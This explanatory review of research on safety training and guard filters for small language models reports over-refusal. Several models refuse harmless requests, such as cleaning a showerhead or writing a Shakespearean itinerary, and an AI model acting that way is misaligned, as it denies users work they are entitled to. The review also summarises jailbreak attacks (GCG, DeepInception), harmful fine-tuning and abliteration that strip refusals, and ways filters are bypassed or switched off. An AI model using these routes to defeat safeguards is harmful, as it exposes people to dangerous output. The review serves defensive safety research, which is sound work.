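Controlled comparisons below 1 billion parameters are rare, but one exists for Qwen3 0.6B. Training on fixed refusals made the model comply with fewer harmful prompts than ThinkSafe did, but it also made the model decline five in six harmless ones. The fixed-refusal method used only 1,000 examples, whereas ThinkSafe used a much larger set that included harmless prompts, so the form of the refusals cannot explain the whole difference.

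Model size still mattered, as ThinkSafe removed about four-fifths of the 4B model's harmful answers but only two-fifths of the 0.6B model's. The smallest model could write refusals, since the filter discarded fewer than 5% of its answers when the instruction told it to refuse. It apparently had trouble learning to refuse without the instruction.

Training on self-written examples also did little damage to mathematics and science scores. Qwen3 0.6B lost one percentage point on average, compared with five when it learned from the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. But Qwen3 1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on text from DeepSeek's 1.5B model, even though the two are similar in size. The gap in ability between teacher and student, which Shi and colleagues blame for poor teaching, can therefore be only part of the problem, because a teacher with an unfamiliar way of writing can also do harm.

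Lee and colleagues also removed the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the harmless answers. In the 7B DeepSeek model, the average of the three harmful rates and the over-refusal rate rose from 29.5% to 44.4%. In Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, it fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, although mathematics and science scores dropped by two points. There is therefore no sign that written reasoning made the smallest model safer.

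### Refusing some requests within a topic

*Safety for Whom?* adapts this method to a narrower task. A civics tutor, for instance, may need to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about the same election. The study trained Qwen3 8B, which is slightly above the size range for small models, to make this distinction.

A single instruction to refuse failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.9% of the harmful political prompts. These may be the hardest examples, so instead of discarding them, the researchers tried again with progressively firmer instructions until only 0.2% of the prompts lacked an acceptable refusal. Training on the resulting refusals raised the model's refusal rate on harmful political prompts from 9% to 85%. Unsafe answers on three general test sets fell from 26% to 0.1%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, so much of the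 apparent gain in general safety may have come from the model refusing more prompts of every kind.

Training on harmless examples corrected much of this over-refusal, especially when the model had written the answers itself. In a version trained on refusals from single attempts, over-refusal was 15.2% when the answers to harmless prompts came from another model and 5.2% when they were verified answers from Qwen3. The researchers also rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones on the same subject and added about 5,000 of them to the training data. On new matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, this reduced refusals of the harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also reduced refusals of the harmful ones from 91.9% to 87.7%.

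### A steered copy as the teacher

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) also use a model as its own teacher, but they change its activations instead of its instructions. They calculate a refusal direction from 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests and add it to the activations of a copy of the model at every token. The copy refuses nearly everything; the steered Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, produced a warning that cleaning a showerhead was unsafe.

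Copying this teacher completely would ruin the student, so SafeSteer limits what the student learns. The researchers compare the two models' probabilities for every token and choose the 50 tokens that steering most consistently makes more likely. The student then writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts, and training adjusts it at each token to reduce

loss = Σ *p*ₛ(*v*) × log( *p*ₛ(*v*) ÷ *p*ₜ(*v*) ).

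The sum covers only the 50 chosen tokens *v*, where *p*ₛ(*v*) is the student's probability for a token and *p*ₜ(*v*) is the teacher's. Each term, taken alone, is smallest when the student's probability is about 37% of the teacher's, so the loss does not require the student to copy the teacher's probabilities fully.

The choice of tokens determines what the student learns. When the researchers looked only at the first token of each refusal, they found words such as "Sorry". When they looked at the first seven, they also found "illegal" and "harmful", which are part of the reasons for refusing. But when an unsteered Llama 3 8B wrote the text for choosing tokens, the list was mostly paragraph breaks, and training on it raised harmful compliance on one test set from 1% to 75%.

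With the normal procedure, average harmful compliance over seven test sets fell from 2.9% to 0.9% in Qwen3 4B and from 5.3% to 4.1% in Llama 3.2 3B. General ability fell by 0.3 points in Qwen and 0.8 in Llama. Another method reduced Llama's harmful compliance further, to 2.7%, but lowered its general ability by almost six points. The students still answered at least 96% of 805 ordinary instructions, so they had not picked up the teacher's tendency to refuse everything. This is an easy test of over-refusal, however, because the instructions were not designed to resemble harmful ones.

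SafeSteer adds no written reasoning, which keeps answers short. Its models already refused almost every harmful request before training, so the results show that it can refine a working refusal mechanism but not that it can create one.

### What each method needs

| Method | Who writes or guides the refusals | Training prompts | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | A 14B reasoning model and a 14B chat model | About 12,500 harmful, 1,750 ordinary | Two A100 processors |
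| ThinkSafe | The model itself, told to refuse | Up to 40,000, harmful and harmless together | Two H100 processors |
| *Safety for Whom?* | The model itself, told to refuse with growing firmness | About 40,000 harmful, plus thousands of harmless | One H200 processor |
| SafeSteer | A steered copy of the model | 100 harmful, plus 320 requests to find the direction | Two H100 processors |

All this is data-centre hardware, but a small company could rent it. For Qwen3 0.6B, ThinkSafe took about three hours, including writing the examples. Reinforcement learning took 21 hours and gave a worse balance of safety and over-refusal.

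Methods without an outside teacher require fewer resources, but they rely on the model already being able to refuse, a limit that Lee et al. and Li et al. both acknowledge. They might therefore not work for TinyLlama, whose internal refusal mechanism nobody has tested. EASE takes its reasoning from another model and might work better on TinyLlama, but its three student models were also instruction-tuned and refused most plain harmful requests.

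DeepSeek's 1.5B model comes closest to a test case because it may never have had refusal training. ThinkSafe reduced its harmful compliance only from 67% to 56%. Three methods that used text from larger teacher models did slightly worse, leaving it at 60–63%.

### Losing the refusal at the end of the reasoning

Some models that comply with harmful requests after long reasoning seem to recognize the harm along the way. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activation whether it would refuse, then applied it throughout the reasoning. In DeepSeek's distilled 7B and 8B models, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning and the answer begins. Models that refused reliably showed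 little or no drop.

The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff and describe it as the suppression of an intention to refuse. But the probe may have learned to detect harmful subject matter instead, because its training examples paired refusals of harmful requests with ordinary answers to ordinary requests. If so, the models detect harm but fail to act on it, much like the fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues studied, in which the harm signal also weakened just before the answer.

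Changing the network provides better evidence. Yin and colleagues found a small number of attention heads that lowered the refusal score at the cliff. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced harmful compliance to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made refusals more common, so more reasoning did not make these models safer when they had learned to reason but not to refuse.

Switching off attention heads can damage a model's other abilities, so the researchers instead chose training data by how far the refusal score dropped by the end of the model's reasoning. For each of 40,000 safety examples in WildJailbreak, they subtracted the final score from the highest score during reasoning. They then fine-tuned the model on the 700 examples with the largest drops, about 1.7% of the total.

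| Training data | Harmful, JailbreakBench: 8B | Harmful, JailbreakBench: 7B | Harmful, WildJailbreak: 8B | Harmful, WildJailbreak: 7B | MMLU-Pro: 8B | MMLU-Pro: 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 45.4% |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 40.7% | 42.9% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 41.7% | 44.7% |

Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the improvement and lowered scores less on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The remaining rates of harmful answers were two to six times as high as after training on the full set, though Yin and colleagues call the safety gains comparable. They also didn't test 700 examples chosen at random. Bianchi and colleagues greatly reduced harmful answers with 500 to 1,000 unselected examples, so a random set might have done nearly as well. Choosing the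 700 also takes extra computation, because the model must first reason through the whole collection.

If refusal disappears at the end of the reasoning, a developer could have the model decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) takes this approach with distilled DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. The models refused harmful requests at high rates and harmless ones relatively rarely, though over-refusal remained noticeable in some settings.

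An early decision about whether to refuse cannot help if the harm becomes apparent only through reasoning. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of DeepSeek's 7B model on long texts. Both were safe every time the text stated the harmful request outright, but they were less reliable when they had to piece it together from scattered fragments.

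## Putting refusals into pretraining

The methods in the last two sections all start with a model already pretrained on web text. Safety pretraining changes the pretraining text so that the model trains on refusals and explanations of harm while it is still learning grammar and facts. Some base models learn to refuse from refusals that happen to be on the web, but safety pretraining supplies far more of them.

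Researchers hope that refusals learned during pretraining will survive later training. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that additional training made models less likely to produce toxic language but did not stop them, and raised the question of whether a model can ever fully forget the toxic text it learned from.

Refusals added after pretraining may also be easy to lose. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that post-training uses far less text than pretraining and often changes the parameters only slightly. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that post-training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and a theory that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. If the theory is right, a model that learned to refuse in pretraining should drift back towards refusing.

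### The four steps behind SafeLM

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) presents the main example, a family of models called SafeLM with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers used the design of Hugging Face's SmolLM2 and trained the models on 600 billion tokens. The models still learned only to predict the next token, but the researchers changed the training text in four steps.

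First, the researchers scored web pages for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5. They trained a small classifier on a sample scored by GPT-4o-mini. The classifier and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then each scored the pages, and each page kept the higher score so that few harmful pages would be missed. This kind of scoring produces false alarms. For example, an article about robotic sunglasses jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball of radiation, and one model the researchers tried gave it a 4.

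Second, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining the harm. In one example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.

Third, the researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or jobs to vary the dialogues. They also had Llama turn the dialogues into articles about the ethics of the request, which they call moral education.

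Finally, they inserted a special warning token at random places in harmful passages, and never in safe ones. The model learns to predict this token like any other, so a high probability for it suggests that the text is becoming harmful. A generation method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations of an answer and, at each step, discards the half in which the warning token is most likely to come next.

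### Compliance before and after fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues compared SafeLM with a model of the same size and design that they had trained on the unaltered text. Base models do not reliably answer requests, so the researchers gave both models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The comparison model produced harmful completions 44% of the time and SafeLM 11%.

All the models then went through instruction tuning that included safety examples. The paper describes their harmful compliance rates after this stage as near zero. It also reports that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled in the next stage, which would put it at about 10%.

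The next stage was fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. Harmful compliance, averaged over four test sets, rose to 38.8% in the ordinary model but only to 8.4% in the best version of SafeLM.

Shang and colleagues, a separate team, published a similar comparison in October 2026. They took the released SafeLM assistant and a version of Hugging Face's SmolLM2 1.7B with the same safety post-training, then fine-tuned both on GSM8K. SafeLM's harmful compliance rose from 0.16% to 0.80%, and SmolLM2's from 2.58% to 14.16%.

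The results point in the same direction as those of the original study but differ in size. The released model's name lists rewriting, refusals and moral education but not tags, and Maini and colleagues reported 20.0% for a version with those three components. Differences in the fine-tuning settings or in how the models generated answers may explain the gap.

Training on mathematics problems is also a mild test of whether a model keeps refusing. Cao and colleagues found that their larger models mostly kept refusing after such training, whereas training on the general instructions in Alpaca raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 percentage points. The SafeLM studies used GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, as their only harmless data, but a company building a chatbot would probably train on something closer to Alpaca.

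SafeLM does not withstand harmful fine-tuning. It complied with 23.2% of harmful requests when Shang and colleagues replaced a fifth of the mathematics problems with harmful examples, and with 40.8% when they replaced two-fifths. Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful examples mixed with a few examples from its own instruction tuning, and its compliance rate rose above 75%.

### What each ingredient added and cost

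Maini and colleagues added the ingredients one after another and fine-tuned each version on GSM8K. General ability is the average score on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Pretraining text | Harmful compliance after fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
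| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | Not reported |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Tags added | About 8% | Not reported |

Moral education lowered compliance by 5.1 points, refusal dialogues by 8.5, and rewriting by 10.2 compared with safe text alone, while tags lowered it by about 12 points. Moral education therefore had the smallest reduction of the four, although the paper credits it with the largest gain. When the researchers used tags only in instruction tuning, compliance after fine-tuning was about 30%, so the timing of the tags mattered.

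The low rate with tags probably also depends on SafeBeam, since Li, Tang and colleagues describe the tags as much less effective without it. This dependence is a drawback for small models. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran SafeBeam with ten continuations at once, which would be slow on a phone. Anyone who downloads the model can also skip SafeBeam and use an ordinary generation method.

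Each version contains the ingredients added before it, so the experiment cannot show how well refusal dialogues would work alone. Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, harmful compliance varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The overall drop is therefore better established than the contribution of any single ingredient.

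*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) found that SafeLM versions combining several safety ingredients generally kept refusing best after someone edited their internals, while versions with only one ingredient were more likely to stop refusing.

The loss in general ability looks negligible, but some of the tests could hardly have detected one because all the versions scored close to chance. They scored 27–29% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%, and 19–21% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%. The version with everything except tags did slightly worse than the ordinary model on trivia (33.3% against 35.2%) and on GSM8K (4.7% against 7.0%), and slightly better on some other tests.

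Shang and colleagues report a much larger loss in performance, with SafeLM averaging 27.4% across four tests and SmolLM2 averaging 48.0%. This comparison is misleading, because the ordinary model that Maini and colleagues trained scored only 27.4% on MMLU, whereas Shang and colleagues' SmolLM2 scored 49.6%. Most of the gap must come from other differences in how the models were built.

The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Maini and colleagues found that safety pretraining made models more helpful on 300 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Li, Tang and colleagues found that SafeLM refused ordinary requests more often than their conventionally pretrained model. It declined to write an itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, calling the style culturally inappropriate, and refused to help advertise diapers. It also followed exact instructions 13% of the time, compared with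 27% for the other model. But the two models had different instruction tuning, so pretraining may not have caused these results.

### Filtering on its own

Many developers already remove some harmful text before pretraining. The objection is that a model that has never read about fraud may fail to recognize a request for help with it.

SafeLM's results fit this objection, since training only on the safest text raised compliance after fine-tuning by five points. A difference that small could be chance. Sam and colleagues, from largely the same team, also found that base models trained only on safe text were the least safe in their study. But the other models in that comparison were trained on rewritten text and refusals, so the result shows the benefit of adding those rather than any harm from filtering.

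The best direct evidence comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo 1B on the same amount of clean web text and added between 0% and 25% from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements. They also wrote more toxic text before their activations were adjusted, but the adjustment removed the toxicity more easily, up to a point.

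The experiment supports the claim that filtering weakens a model's recognition of toxic language. It does not support the claim that filtering weakens refusal, because toxic language is different from a harmful request and none of these models learned to refuse.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents describing well-behaved AI improved a model's behavior more than just removing discussion of misbehaving AI.

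Filtering can also fail because a model works out harmful answers from safe text. Li, Tang and colleagues tested this with invented drugs and a model with 135 million parameters. Their filter allowed text saying that a drug causes heart failure, as a side-effects leaflet would, but removed text that started from heart failure and named a drug to cause it. After fine-tuning on harmless questions, the model still answered 43.2% of questions asking how to cause such an outcome. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought that share close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

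Filtering works better for keeping knowledge of a narrow subject out of a model. Shang and colleagues tested Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers had removed hazardous biology from its pretraining text. After training on GSM8K, its accuracy on questions about that subject rose only from 24.6% to 25.2%. In another model, from which the researchers had removed the knowledge only after pretraining, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.3%.

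### Models that check their own text

Li, Tang and colleagues developed a different kind of safety pretraining, in which the model learns to judge whether what it has just written is safe. They split the pretraining text into short segments, typically up to 100 words, and had a small guard model label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe". They put an end-of-text token after every "Unsafe" label, so the model learned to stop there. They also added similar labels to the instruction-tuning data.

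Models that saw the labels in both pretraining and post-training resisted attacks better than models that saw them only in post-training. This held at all four sizes tested: 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

However, most of the drop in harmful compliance came from labels in post-training. Under one attack, the 1.7B model complied with 64% of harmful requests when trained without labels and 65% when trained with labels only in pretraining. Using labels only in post-training reduced this to 18%, and using them in both stages reduced it to 7%. Pretraining therefore strengthened a behavior that the model still had to learn to use as an assistant during post-training.

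The method is much weaker when the developer does not control later fine-tuning. In the main tests, the researchers mixed a few examples from the model's earlier instruction tuning into the new data and altered the chat template. After training on mathematics, the model complied with none of the harmful requests with these two measures and 20.75% without them. After harmful fine-tuning, it complied with 7% with them and 79.5% without them. People who download a small model and fine-tune it themselves would rarely take either measure.

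### Who can use safety pretraining

Only a developer that trains a model from scratch can fully apply the SafeLM recipe. Li, Chen and colleagues trained each 1-billion-parameter model on up to 25.7 billion tokens in less than 12 hours, using 16 H100 processors. If training time grows in proportion to parameters and tokens, training SafeLM (1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens) would take about 20 days on the same hardware, not counting scoring and rewriting the text. A company could afford this, but someone adapting a downloaded model probably could not.

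Pretraining may not need to include safety text from the start. Sam and colleagues compared introducing it at the start, after 20% of pretraining and after 60%. With ordinary generation, introducing it at about 20% gave the lowest harmful compliance after mathematics fine-tuning, while SafeBeam worked best when the tags were present from the start. Later starts also meant less safety text overall, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Before the safety text was introduced, the models had trained only on safe text, so the result may not apply to models first trained on unfiltered text.

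Developers who cannot repeat pretraining may be able to get similar effects by training a model to imitate one that was pretrained for safety. Shang and colleagues used SafeLM as a teacher for ordinary models. The student generates answers to prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards SafeLM's. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a SmolLM2 student complied with 5.2% of harmful requests, compared with 14.2% after ordinary safety training, and its general ability was unchanged. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rates were 11.6% and 18.7%.

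A teacher without safety pretraining gave no such benefit, leaving the SmolLM2 student at 15.8%. This is good evidence that SafeLM's pretraining matters. However, the SafeLM-taught student's advantage over ordinary safety training disappeared when at least a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

SafeLM's code, data and weights are public, but few people seem to use the model. In July 2026 its Hugging Face page, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, listed 32 downloads in the previous month and one derived model. By comparison, TinyLlama's chat model has had millions of downloads in a month. In June 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues described SafeLM as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model.

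Developers have adopted filtering more readily than the rest of the recipe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text, then teaching the model safety principles in post-training. Google also filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data.

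## Separate filters in place of built-in refusal

Developers who cannot retrain a small model can put safeguards around it. A filter can refuse harmful requests for a model that never refuses them, but it also makes mistakes, uses memory on the device and works only while it is switched on.

A safety reminder is text that a chat app adds to the user's request, so that the chat model reads the two together. An input filter checks the request before it reaches the chat model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Either filter can be a list of forbidden phrases or a guard model. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) points out that developers train guard models specifically to label text as safe or unsafe, while ordinary chat models only approximate that task by writing text.

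A filter can block a request whatever the chat model would have done with it. A reminder leaves the decision to the chat model.

### Reminding a model to refuse

Wang and colleagues' safety reminder, added after each request, mainly helped the model families that already refused well. The table shows their average results for each family under GCG, the attack that adds odd characters to a request.

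| Family | Harmful compliance under GCG | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 and 3.5 | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 51.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemma | 36.8% | 20.0% |
| Qwen | 56.8% | 41.9% |
| H2O-Danube | 68.6% | 64.0% |
| SmolLM and SmolLM2 | 55.7% | 54.5% |
| MobileLLaMA | 60.0% | 66.4% |

Wang and colleagues describe the reduction in the safer families as "32-74% of the original value". Their detailed results show that this is roughly the share of compliance that remained, rather than the size of the fall. Compliance fell by about two-thirds in the Phi models and about a quarter in the Qwen models.

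Results for individual models also suggest that a reminder can help a model use an existing ability to refuse but cannot give it that ability. With the reminder, harmful compliance under GCG fell by more than half in seven models, all of which had complied with 30% or fewer of the direct requests. Two of them, Fox-1 and StableLM-Zephyr 3B, belong to families that Wang and colleagues classed as weak, but both already refused direct requests fairly well.

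Given the reminder, Qwen 7B began one answer with "Sure" but then warned the user that the request was illegal and unethical. OLMo 7B apologized and promised a responsible answer, then supplied the harmful content anyway. MobileLLaMA 2.7B complied as if there were no reminder.

However, the reminder did not always help much, even when a model had learned to refuse. The three Qwen models with half a billion parameters refused most direct requests, but under GCG the reminder hardly helped two of them and only modestly helped the third. Very small models may have trouble applying a general instruction to a confusing prompt.

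The reminder also did little for direct requests. TinyLlama's rate fell from 71.4% to 65.7%, a change of four questions out of 70, while Llama 3.2 1B's rose from 21.4% to 28.6%, a change of five. Rates moved by as much as five questions in another of the study's tests, where nothing about the direct requests had changed, so neither result is good evidence of a real effect.

### Filters that do not judge harm

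That other test used a perplexity filter, which blocks text that is very unlikely according to a language model. Wang and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to score each prompt. The filter reduced harmful compliance under GCG to almost zero in most models, because the characters GCG adds look like gibberish. It blocked none of the 70 direct requests, because the researchers had set the limit high enough to let them all through. Such filters detect strange text, so they miss harmful requests written in normal English, such as "How do I steal a car?"

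Retokenization, another defense tested, splits the words of a prompt into unusual pieces before the model reads them. It reduced TinyLlama's compliance with direct requests from 71.4% to 21.4%, and SmolLM2 135M's from 47.1% to zero, but the models still did not refuse. MobiLlama 1B, for instance, read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave an irrelevant answer. Models would misread harmless requests in the same way.

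### Filters that judge the request

Yi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 8B as an input filter for four small models, including TinyLlama. They tested it against GCG and DeepInception, an attack that hides a request inside a layered story. The models gave harmful answers to 20–80% of the prompts without the filter and 0–2% with it.

Llama Guard 3 both filtered the requests and judged whether the answers were harmful. If it fails to recognize some kind of harm, it may let the request through and then label the answer safe, so the true rate of harmful answers could be higher than 2%. The filter is larger than every small model it protected. Yi and colleagues did not test it on direct or harmless requests, so they did not measure how often it would block a legitimate question.

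Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, measured input and output checks separately on Qwen3 4B. The input check combined pattern rules with a small Meta model for detecting attacks, and the output check screened the finished answer. The table shows the results on 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench.

| Checks in use | Harmful compliance | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.75% | 2.5 seconds |
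| Output check only | 6.75% | 4.0 seconds |
| Input check only | 0.25% | 0.3 seconds |
| Both | 0.25% | 0.3 seconds |

The input check did nearly all the filtering, and it saved time because a blocked request never reaches the chat model. The output check could run only after the model had answered, and it examined the answer partly by generating further versions for comparison. The output check may matter more when a harmless-looking request leads to a harmful answer, which HarmBench rarely tests.

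The protection looked weaker on a different set of prompts. With both kinds of check, the system blocked 88% of 200 harmful prompts, compared with 69% for Qwen3 4B on its own. It also blocked 21 of 200 harmless prompts, compared with three for Qwen3 alone. Filters, like refusal training, can therefore cause over-refusal.

Qwen3 4B already refused most harmful requests, so its results cannot show whether a filter would protect a model that rarely refuses. Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *LiteLMGuard*. They built an input filter from ELECTRA, a compact text classifier, and ran it in an Android chat app. Three of the seven models they tested, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM 2.5, gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of direct requests. The filter removed at least 87% of unsafe answers on average across the models, on test prompts separate from the filter's training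 data.

The size of that improvement is less certain than it appears, because the researchers counted answers as safe when an automatic judge recognized a refusal. Nonsense from a weak model could therefore have counted as unsafe, while a blocked request counted as safe. Still, the filter must have stopped most of the harmful prompts, and it did so without help from the chat model.

Even with a good filter, it still matters whether the chat model can refuse:

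harmful output rate = share of harmful requests the filter misses × share of those that the model answers harmfully.

If a filter misses 12% of harmful requests and the model behind it answers 70% of those, 8.4% of all harmful requests get a harmful answer. If the model answers only 20% of them, the figure falls to 2.4%. The real benefit of the model's own refusal may be smaller, because wording that gets a harmful request past the filter may also get it past the model.

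### Five defences compared

Jaiswal and colleagues compared five defences on six small models, using the same 74 adversarial prompts for each combination of defence and model. The table shows the results they highlight.

| Defence | Where it acts | How it works | Vulnerable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Before the model | Looks for known attack phrases and patterns | About 42% for Llama 3.2 3B, over 30% for Gemma 3 1B |
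| Vector defence | Before the model | Compares the prompt's meaning with stored examples of attacks | About 25–30% for the larger models |
| System prompt | In the prompt | Adds safety rules and tells the model that users cannot override them | About 39% for Llama 3.2 3B, near zero for Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B |
| Voting | After the model | Generates several answers and chooses one by a safety vote | About 13–15% for Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B |
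| "Self-defence" | After the model | Has a judge model approve or reject the answer | About 9.5% for Llama 3.2 1B, zero for Qwen3 4B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B |

Self-defence worked best and input filtering worst. Jaiswal and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as a separate judge, so self-defence in their experiment was an output filter. The result therefore favours external protection, provided that the filter can assess meaning and does not just search for phrases. Jaiswal and colleagues instead give self-defence as an example of "intrinsic" refusal, and conclude that intrinsic refusal protects models better than external filters do. The apparent conflict with the results from Zhou and colleagues is also smaller than it seems, because their successful input check used a trained model as well as pattern rules.

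The study cannot show how much any defence improved a model's safety, because the researchers used longer and more elaborate prompts for the defended models than for the undefended ones. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, for example, gave a vulnerable answer to one of 73 jailbreak prompts without a defence, but to about 13–15% of the new prompts with voting. Voting is unlikely to have made the model less safe, so the new prompts were probably harder. A fair test would have also run the 74 new prompts with every defence switched off.

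The defences may also have contributed little to some of the best scores. Qwen3 4B had completed none of its runs in the earlier jailbreak test, and the researchers did not report how many answers it produced under self-defence, so its score of zero there is weaker evidence that the defence worked. They did not report tests of the defences on harmless prompts either.

### Fitting a guard model on a phone

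An 8-billion-parameter guard is too large for most phones, so developers have tried to make smaller ones. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, describe how Meta reduced a guard based on Llama 3.2 1B from 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes:

1. They removed four of the model's 16 layers and some of the neurons in the rest.
2. They stored most of its parameters with 4 bits each instead of 16.
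3. They cut its output vocabulary from about 128,000 tokens to 20, since a guard needs only words such as "safe" and "unsafe" and the numbers of its harm categories.
4. They trained it to match the judgments of an 8-billion-parameter guard, which recovered some of the accuracy lost in compression.

The table compares three versions on Meta's internal test. F1 combines the share of unsafe items that a guard catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A perfect F1 score is 1. The false alarm rate is the share of safe items that the guard labels unsafe.

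| Guard | Size | F1, English | False alarms, English | F1, Hindi | False alarms, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.9 GB | 0.939 | 4.0% | 0.871 | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 2.8 GB | 0.899 | 9.0% | 0.815 | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, compressed | 0.4 GB | 0.904 | 8.4% | 0.782 | 10.4% |

Compression barely reduced performance in English, although it did lower the F1 score in Hindi. The two small guards raised about twice as many false alarms as the 8B guard, a larger difference than compression made. At its English false-alarm rate, the compressed guard would wrongly flag 84 of every 1,000 safe items like those in the test.

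On a Motorola Razr phone, the compressed guard took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token, so checking both the request and the answer could add about five seconds. The guard also takes up 440 megabytes, about a sixth of the size of Gemma 4 E2B, one of Google's models for phones, which takes up about 2.6 gigabytes in the app that *Less Is More* describes. The added delay and size are noticeable, but many phones can still run the guard.

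Qwen3Guard, from the developers of the Qwen models, comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, reports that Qwen3Guard's main version labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial and also identifies whether an answer is a refusal. The refusal label would help testers separate refusals from other harmless answers. The ordinary Qwen3 0.6B model gives a rough idea of the smallest guard's memory needs. According to *Less Is More*, it takes up 614 megabytes and runs on phones with at least 2 gigabytes of memory.

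Most guards check an answer only after the chat model has finished it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces a streaming version that checks each token as the chat model writes it, so an app can stop a harmful answer partway through. This avoids a long wait at the end, but the guard has to run alongside the chat model, and the user may see the first few words before the answer is stopped.

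*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer guard from NVIDIA with 4 billion parameters. It can read images, covers 12 languages and accepts a developer's own safety policy. On three text tests, its average F1 score was 0.85 for requests and 0.83 for answers, slightly below Qwen3Guard's 0.89 and 0.86. Qwen3Guard's scores may not hold for its 0.6B version. All these scores come from different tests than Meta's, so they do not show that Llama Guard is better.

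Nemotron 3.5 took about 33 milliseconds on average to check text against a custom policy. It would probably be much slower on a phone, given how long Meta's far smaller guard took on one. It would need about 2 gigabytes if stored with 4 bits per parameter.

LiteLMGuard is the fastest guard with published test results on phones, taking about 135 milliseconds on average across three Android phones. It checks only the request, so it cannot catch harm that first appears in the answer.

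More demanding checks still take several seconds on recent hardware. *MobileGrail* (2026) tests guards for AI agents that operate a phone by looking at its screen and tapping buttons. On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite processor, a guard based on Qwen 3.5 2B took a median of 4.7 seconds and used 3.67 gibibytes of memory. A 1.6-billion-parameter guard took 5.64 seconds but used only 1.10 gibibytes. Sending the same task to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took 5.11 seconds, so running the guard on the phone took about as long and kept the screen's contents private.

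Small guards also tend to be easier to fool. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) compared smaller and larger guards from three families. They found that misleading text caused the smaller ones to miss harmful answers more often, by about 6 to 7.5 percentage points on average.

### When the user controls the device

A filter on a company's server checks every request that passes through it. On a personal device, the filter is usually a separate program or file, so the owner can remove it or open the chat model in another app. The Android app that Nakka and colleagues built had a setting for turning LiteLMGuard on and off, which they needed for their comparison.

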